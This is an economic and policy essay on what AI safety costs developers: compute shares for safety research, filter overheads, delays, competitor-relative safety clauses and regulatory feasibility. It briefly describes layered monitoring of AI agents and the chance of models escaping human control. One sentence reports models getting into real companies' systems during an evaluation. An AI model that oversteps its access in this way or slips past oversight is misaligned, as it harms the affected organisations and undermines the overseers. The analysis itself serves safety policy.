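Anthropic published a second figure, about 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. Soni, writing for Reuters, and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, took it to be the safety share of the research that AI itself carries out. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research took up 12% of all research computing, which would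 make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. Both readings are arithmetically possible, so the 6% is the safer figure to use.

The 6% is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to Raj, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time while using less computing than training a frontier model. The figure also covers only research, so it probably leaves out filters that run while customers use Claude.

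### From a share to a sum of money

Anthropic's accounts don't report safety spending, but it can be roughly estimated from them. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and most of its computing went to research. If research took between half and all of that money, and the July week was typical, safety research used between about $270 million and $540 million of computing in six months. That is 1.6% to 3.3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. The estimate excludes the cost of salaries, outside testers and delays.

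Others have proposed much larger shares, two of which Gan (2026) describes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and his colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

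These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. Bengio's third covers salaries as well as computing, and ethical use as well as safety. OpenAI's 20% was a share of a fixed amount of computing. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his scenario, 20% of today's computing is 5% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after two. A company could keep such a pledge while safety's share of its computing fell below Anthropic's 6%.

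A developer can raise safety's share of research computing without spending more money by moving some of its existing chips from capability research, which makes models more powerful, to safety research. This would slow capability research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing raised to the power 0.45. By that formula, with labour unchanged, doubling safety's share from 6% to 12% would slow capability research by about 3%, or 11 days a year. Raising it to a third would slow it by about 14%, or seven weeks a year.

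Gan's model has a similar exponent, 0.5, which gives a slowdown of 16% for the larger shift. Both exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli was using his to explain why Anthropic's research had accelerated. Still, they suggest that a developer could double its safety research with only a small slowdown, but that raising safety's share to a third would slow it much more.

### What a filter adds to the bill

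Some safeguards run every time a customer uses a model. A filter that reads each question and answer needs its own computing. Its overhead is that extra computing as a percentage of what the model uses to serve the customer.

Suppose the invented developer, with its $40 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit, spends $20 billion a year on computing, including $6 billion to serve customers. The total is realistic, since Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing in the first nine months of 2026. The table shows what filters with different overheads would cost.

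| Overhead | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 million | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 5% | $300 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 25% | $1.5 billion | 3.75% | 37.5% |

This developer reaches both of OSHA's thresholds, 1% of revenue and 10% of profit, at an overhead of about 6.7%. A filter with 25% overhead would look ruinous and one with 1% would look trivial, although both might block the same requests. The result therefore depends on how well engineers have designed the filter, and a developer that has just built its first version will honestly report a high number. A regulator should ask when the developer measured the overhead and what it has since tried to reduce it.

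### Delays without a price

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models got into real companies' systems during an evaluation. Anthropic separately delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. Neither decision has a published cost.

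In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of decisions that cost the company something. The list includes aggressively filtering biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China, but it doesn't include the amounts. thezvi agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

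Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose from about $3.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $5.7 billion in the third, an increase of about $600 million each month. Suppose a new model would have brought in one such increase, and the company released it a month late. If customers went elsewhere for good, the delay cost $600 million. If they bought the same things a month later, it cost only the interest, about $2.5 million at 5% a year. The actual cost could be anywhere between these figures, and because one is 240 times the other, a developer has a lot of room to pick a convenient estimate.

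There is some evidence that falling behind rivals costs AI developers money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports slower growth, which thezvi attributes mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to rivals' models. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in three months. Neither writer links the slowdown to a safety delay, and some customers may have disliked the new models for other reasons.

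### Putting Anthropic's accounts through the screen

Anthropic added third-quarter results to its share-sale filing on 2 November 2026. The table applies OSHA's screen to each quarter as if a regulator had required Anthropic to buy a safeguard like the invented one, at $200 million a year or $50 million a quarter. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives the revenue and operating results for April to September. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

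| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | 1.1% | −3.0% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | 0.3% | −8.8% |

The same safeguard cost just over OSHA's revenue threshold in the first quarter but well under it by the third, because the company's revenue had grown so fast.

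The profit column works only for the second quarter, because the ratio is meaningless for a company that makes a loss. A loss of $1.7 billion gives −3.0% and a much smaller loss gives −8.8%, so the burden appears to shrink towards zero as losses grow.

Averaging Anthropic's operating results over several years still gives a loss. The company lost $2.98 billion from operations in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

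Changing the definition of profit can give a positive percentage even when a company reports a loss, but the percentage then depends on the definition chosen. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation programme. Without the donation charges, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, and the safeguard would cost 3.5% of it. The company's own adjusted measure, which also excludes share-based pay, gives a profit of about $2.5 billion, and the safeguard would cost 2% of that. A regulator could therefore get −8.8%, 3.5% or 2% for the same quarter, although the company's ability to pay is the same in each case.

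### Cash, contracts and the next downturn

Cash is a better measure of what a developer can afford. Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. A $200 million safeguard would use 0.15% of the total. The company's debt was only $6.2 billion, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion, despite the reported losses.

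If the estimate that Anthropic spends 1.6% to 3.3% of its revenue on safety research is roughly right, that spending alone already exceeds OSHA's threshold, and the company has not run short of money. OSHA's thresholds look very modest for a company growing this quickly.

The best argument that AI developers can't afford safety is that their future revenue may be less certain than their future costs. Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, and $70 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back when they like. If demand fell, the company would still owe much of the money for chips, and safety staff and monitoring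 would be among the easier costs to cut.

That is a real danger, but it doesn't show that safety is unaffordable. Some of the contracts can be cancelled. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, for example, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. The company also chose its contracts. American nuclear regulators ignore money already spent on a plant, and there seems to be no reason to treat a lease on chips differently. A regulator worried about a downturn could require developers to set aside a year of safety spending in advance, which would be a tiny deposit for a $200 million safeguard.

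### Chips that could be earning money

Developers have a stronger argument in the opportunity cost of scarce chips, which doesn't appear in accounts as the costs discussed so far do. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it treats its computing as "a single, fungible pool". An hour of computing used for safety is therefore taken from a customer or an experiment.

The invented developer earns $40 billion from $6 billion of computing for customers, or $6.67 per dollar of computing. If the full $200 million safeguard is all computing taken from customers, the company loses about $1.3 billion of sales and saves almost nothing, because it has paid for the chips either way. The loss is a third of its profit and more than 3% of its revenue, so the safeguard fails a screen that it passed easily when its cost was counted as $200 million.

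In version A, where the accident kills 10,000 people, the safeguard prevents $65 million of harm a year. The lost sales are 20 times that, which exceeds even the largest disproportion factor that British regulators usually apply. In version B, where the accident kills a million people, the safeguard prevents $6.5 billion of harm a year, almost five times its cost.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because the $6.67 is an average. A sensible company would drop its least valuable work first, such as cheap bulk jobs that can wait until night, rather than take chips from its best customers. If that work earns $2 for each dollar of computing, the loss is $400 million, which is right at the thresholds.

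Developers can also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows that a company can get extra capacity quickly if it pays. CNN Chile reports that this capacity cost significantly more than computing under contracts of several years. If the premium is 50%, the hypothetical safeguard costs $300 million and the developer loses no sales. So even when chips are scarce, a developer can't claim that a safeguard costs more than the extra chips needed to make up for it, unless no supplier has any to sell.

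A rule for the whole industry could raise that ceiling. If four developers all had to buy extra chips in the same month, the price might jump, and a quote that one company got before the rule would be too low. This is a good reason to phase in a requirement that uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take up a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, which would shrink the spare half.

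In its IPO filing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is at least eight times the $200 million a year that the invented safeguard costs. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that some of these customers were rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, so only part of the money has to do with safety. If other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic could block rule-breakers sooner and recover much of the lost revenue by selling the chips they were using to those customers. A developer can argue that it has sold out of computing or that each blocked user is a lost sale, but it is hard to see how both can be true.

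### Who should give up the chips

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra computing for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In his model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe during a period of rapid AI progress, while limiting customers' losses and delays to new capabilities.

At the start, the developer gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. One kind of danger grows with every month that people use a powerful model, and another grows with every step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both from then on, so computing given to it early protects more of the period than computing given to it late.

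Moving chips from serving customers to safety work doesn't change the development timetable, but moving them from capability research does, since halving research computing slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. The slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. It also exposes people to existing models for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished product.

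Whether chips for safety should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends on how much computing customers would get once that research has finished and its chips are available for other uses. If customers would then get more than about 63.5% of all computing, they would benefit so much from the research finishing early that the chips should come from them. If they would get less, capability research should contribute as well. In Gan's starting case, customers would get 95% if they could use every freed chip and 45% if they could use none. How many they could use depends on the hardware, and nobody knows the number yet.

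The cheaper source of chips for safety also depends on how much a developer spends on research now. When capability research takes more than 64% of the chips, research is the cheaper source whatever happens later. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Such a company has a weak claim that safety would have to come out of customers' service, because it could first draw on its large research budget, at less cost to customers.

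If customers pay, giving up the equivalent of about two months of service, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

Those percentages come from what Gan calls a conditional scenario built on risk judgements, so they are not forecasts. He takes many of his inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the 18 months, or how much safety a given amount of safety research produces, and the results depend heavily on the second. The model also measures cost by what customers lose, not by the developer's profit, so it cannot show whether a company can afford a rule. Its main use is to show that a company chooses whether safety comes out of sales.

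### Saving the costly checks for the dangerous tasks

A good objection to the scarcity argument is that it assumes a developer applies a safeguard equally to everything a model does, when most of what models do is harmless. A developer could use an expensive safeguard only on the few tasks that could go badly wrong, such as changes to a hospital's records or work on the next AI model. The safeguard might be a second, slower model that checks every step, or a more thoroughly vetted model.

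The table shows how much total computing increases when some tasks need 10 or 100 times as much as usual and the rest stay the same.

| Share of tasks with the safeguard | Each costs 10 times as much | Each costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 990% |

A safeguard that multiplies the cost of a task by 100 raises the total by only about 10% if one task in a thousand needs it. For the invented developer, that is still $594 million a year, which is above OSHA's thresholds. A safeguard that multiplies the cost by 10 would add $54 million. Using such expensive safeguards is workable only when dangerous tasks are very rare, because the added cost grows in proportion to their share of all tasks.

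The developer also has to find the dangerous tasks. One way is to sort every task with a cheap check, which adds a small overhead and makes mistakes. If the check misses a fifth of the dangerous tasks, even a perfect safeguard leaves a fifth of the risk. For the invented developer, that would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a larger reduction than the $200 million safeguard achieves. An attacker who splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces could make the check miss many more. The other way is to arrange the work so that dangerous tasks happen in only one place, much as a firm gives a few employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else ask them.

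Anthropic already monitors its own AI agents in layers. One monitor screens every action beforehand. According to Raj, a second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. If a reviewer spent a whole day on each of those 50, ten people could do the work, at a company with about 5,300 employees. Layers can therefore make human review affordable, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions got through, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

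Developers can't reduce the cost of some safeguards by concentrating them on particular uses of a model. Protection against theft has to cover the whole model, because a thief who has it can use it for anything. The same is true of tests before release and research into how models work. A developer making a claim about cost should therefore specify which kind of safeguard it means.

### What a claim of infeasibility should disclose

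Two proposals for slowing AI development address how to measure what companies use their computing power for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job it runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of work and the model involved, and to publish a breakdown of the total. In one of their examples, capability research takes 66% of the computing before a slowdown and 20% after it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose definitions for sorting the jobs. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

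That rule also suits cost claims. A company that wants to escape a safety requirement gains if its safety spending looks large, so it has a reason to label doubtful work as safety. Accuracy is a bigger problem. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% when companies are trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is as large as the entire share of Anthropic's research computing that went to safety work in July. A regulator with an audit that accurate could catch a company hiding a huge training run but might not be able to tell whether safety's share had doubled.

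Logs would cover only part of a cost claim anyway. A developer that says it cannot carry out or afford a safeguard should disclose:

- The extra chip-hours the safeguard uses, measured with and without it, for the cheapest version that gives the same protection.
- How it divided all its computing among capability research, safety research, customers and its own internal use, over a year instead of a chosen week.
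- Evidence that chips are scarce, including what it last paid for short-term capacity, any supplier's refusal to sell more, and what its least valuable work earns.
- Its cash, its profit with non-cash charges shown separately, and which of its contracts it can cancel.
- For a delay, the sales it expected before the delay and the sales it later made.
- Why it cannot limit the safeguard to the riskiest tasks.

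Anthropic could probably supply much of this information from its existing records. It has divided up one week's computing, it logs its agents' actions, and it has prepared detailed accounts for investors. Its sales forecasts and supplier prices are commercially sensitive, but a regulator could see them in confidence and publish the ratios that decided the case. The regulator should give most weight to documents the company wrote before anyone proposed the rule. A forecast a company prepared for its own board, when it had no reason to make safety look expensive, is better evidence than one it wrote for the regulator.

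## The argument that competitors spend less

A developer that could easily pay for a safeguard can still object that its rivals don't pay for it. The strongest version of the argument is that safeguards take money, chips and time, so a company that adopts them alone releases its product later or charges more for it. Its customers and investors then move to less careful companies, which build the most powerful models, so the careful company loses its position and the world is hardly safer.

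The benefit lost depends on how many customers leave and how dangerous their new supplier is. Suppose the invented developer installs its full safeguard, which halves its yearly chance of an accident that would kill a million people (version B). Suppose also that a developer's risk rises in proportion to the use of its models. The table shows the expected deaths avoided each year, after allowing for the extra risk at rivals.

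| Customers who leave | Rivals as dangerous as the developer used to be | Rivals twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| 10% | 450 | 350 |
| 20% | 400 | 200 |
| A third | 333 | 0 |
| Half | 250 | 250 more deaths |

If a safeguard drives customers to rivals that are as dangerous as the developer was before adding it, the safeguard does less good but no net harm. It does net harm only if the rivals are more dangerous than the developer was and enough customers leave.

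### What companies have written down

Several companies have put the argument into their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 13 frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. These companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and allow a competitor's model to be the baseline.

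| Company | Version | What the framework allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Adjusting security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
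| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if the harm would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Judging a model by what it adds to existing tools, including models that are free to download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Judging a model by what it adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim.

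Anthropic has loosened its safety policy over time. The first version, in 2023, let it relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could relax them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It promised to press the US government to regulate in that case. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

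Anthropic made a similar argument to investors when it declined to slow down alone. According to thezvi, it also told them it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve its own successors.

None of the six frameworks openly states that strict safeguards would put the company at a disadvantage, though Williams and colleagues suspect that this worry motivated the clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI argue instead that their own safeguards would do little good once a rival had released a dangerous model. Because this argument is about the safeguards' effectiveness rather than their cost, outsiders can test it without seeing the company's accounts.

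### What a company would have to check

Williams and colleagues identify three things a company must establish before it can rely on a competitor's weaker safeguards:

1. The rival's model really has the dangerous ability. This is hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and two different methods can protect people equally well.
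3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The frameworks don't explain how a company would work this out.

The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival already sells a model that would provide it. A second unprotected model adds danger unless he knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think he probably would gain from using both, because models have different strengths.

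Some harms grow with the number of people exposed, so a second company that stops guarding against dangerous medical advice will hurt additional users. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%, and escaped systems might also help each other.

Safety could decline even if companies judge each increase in risk accurately. If ten successive decisions each raise total risk by 5%, every company can fairly call its own increase small, but total risk ends up 63% higher. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this decline, but the minimum level of protection it requires would still fall whenever the rival weakened its safeguards.

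Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops cancer after jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet courts in some places would hold all five liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger, added a safeguard and then removed it would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

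### When competition rewards safety

Some customers will pay for safety, although the argument assumes that spending on it loses business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking loses money or reputation. An agency that pays for extra safety training has fewer such accidents, so its costs fall and it can take sales from the other agencies.

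Competition therefore generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it bargains over its fee and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. A legal minimum raises safety spending in this model, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

The finding does not extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out. The model covers small errors whose cost falls on the business using the AI. In version B, most of the victims would be strangers to that business, so it has little reason to pay for their protection. The main model also has only one supplier, so it cannot show whether competition makes frontier developers more or less careful.

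### One careful company among several

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning, but the developer takes into account only part of the danger its speed adds.

A developer agrees to one more month of delay only if the delay lowers its cumulative hazard, roughly the monthly risks added up, by enough. For three racing developers the required reduction is 3r + 2κπ:

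- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much they prefer money sooner.
- κ is 0.075 and measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half.

The required reduction is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. If a rule binds all three companies, none can gain a head start, and each counts all of the danger. The required reduction then falls to r alone, 0.25% a month, so the industry accepts far more delay.

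In Gan's main scenario, all three developers race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two slow a little as well, and the chance falls to 57%. A rule for all three reduces it to 6%. One company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

This supports the argument that restraint is much less effective when one developer acts alone, but it undermines the claim that such restraint is pointless, since cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit. As in Gan's model of safety computing, the figures are illustrative, and he chooses κ so that the developers race as fast as he assumed. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the rest of the companies' value, rivals speed up when one developer slows slightly.

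Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would hold back without any rule. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both companies' profits. What the companies do depends on how dangerous a race would be:

- If the danger is low, both race.
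- If it is moderate, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, holding back is stable and constant racing is not.

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is how quickly a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

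Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and a danger of 0.9. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader's total expected profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced. That loss is enough to keep it racing, although it would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same. So a developer can honestly say that competition prevents it from being careful, even when both companies would be better off if both were careful.

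Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that can hide its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival responds. If the danger is moderate, companies that can hide models this way will keep holding back only if the time between building a model and releasing it is short. This gives regulators who want companies to hold back a reason to demand information about unreleased models.

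### Why rivals can't simply agree

The obvious remedy is for the companies to agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits, and an agreement to pause AI development looks like an agreement to limit output. For most other agreements, courts weigh the good effects against the bad.

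Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the law to four ways of organising a pause.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| A company pauses alone, with no understanding between rivals | Little |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause if a model fails a danger test | Considerable, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Companies hire the same auditor, and each promises to pause if anyone's model fails | Still a concern, though the companies could argue that a court should weigh the benefits |
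| A law requires the pause | None |

A company might defend an agreement by comparing it to the rules of a sports league, but the comparison is weak because AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything. Courts have accepted the argument for sport, where rival teams must agree on rules before they have anything to sell.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting. But Felstead warns that even a small chance of a lawsuit may discourage lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation they allow.

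Antitrust law gives developers a fair reason for not simply agreeing with each other to be careful. It also strengthens the case for legislation, because companies can all obey a law without breaking competition rules. A developer that blames its rivals for its own weak safeguards is much less convincing if it opposes such a law.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although both companies' frameworks take competitors' models into account.

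Each signatory promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

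If all six companies kept their promises, none of them would lose much to the others by paying for an auditor, which removes a small part of the competition problem. But the accord does not set an amount of safety spending, a maximum level of risk or a penalty, so a company could meet its terms with a small team and a lenient auditor. Audits could also show companies whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

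The accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, though audits could reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every developer raised safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not reduce it that far, because the companies would still choose their own speed.

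### Binding everyone, except rivals abroad

Regulators have usually answered the competition argument by setting rules that bind all competitors, which is partly why OSHA's feasibility test looks at the whole industry. They seldom let a firm use a rival's poor record as its own standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. The EU AI code's exemption from its security commitment is a narrow exception.

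A domestic rule does not reach firms abroad, so they can spend less on safety. The cotton industry made this complaint about OSHA's dust limit, though the agency's consultants expected little effect. A regulator can reduce this problem for AI by applying its rule to every company that sells in its market, wherever they train their models. That would protect domestic developers' sales at home, but it would not slow a foreign government that builds AI for its own use.

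How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign rival is. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the rival country is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore spend about a year on safety without falling behind.

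Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a one-year delay is enough. The scenario allows 30 months, which is 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as a strict monthly risk limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing devoted to safety, they need at least 17 months. If safety research is only half as productive, they need more than 34, and the regulator must break either the limit or the deadline. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so no regulator can yet promise to keep both.

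A domestic limit can even raise global risk. In Gan's calculations, some rules that lower the leader's own risk have this effect if the rival keeps racing, because they slow the leader late in the race, when models are very powerful and the rival can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. The possible rise in global risk is the strongest support the models give to developers who object to national rules, but it applies only to rules that slow development. Screening customers' questions or guarding a model against theft need not slow development at all.

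Rival governments can also agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on strategic weapons. The United States and China have not yet done so for AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents, but no limit on development.

Even a signed agreement might not last. Both countries' computing keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than six after two years. The agreement holds until about month 19, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than a country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it rules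 out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's assumptions, a pause of that length would need much cheaper inspections, faster responses to cheating, or verified safety research on both sides.
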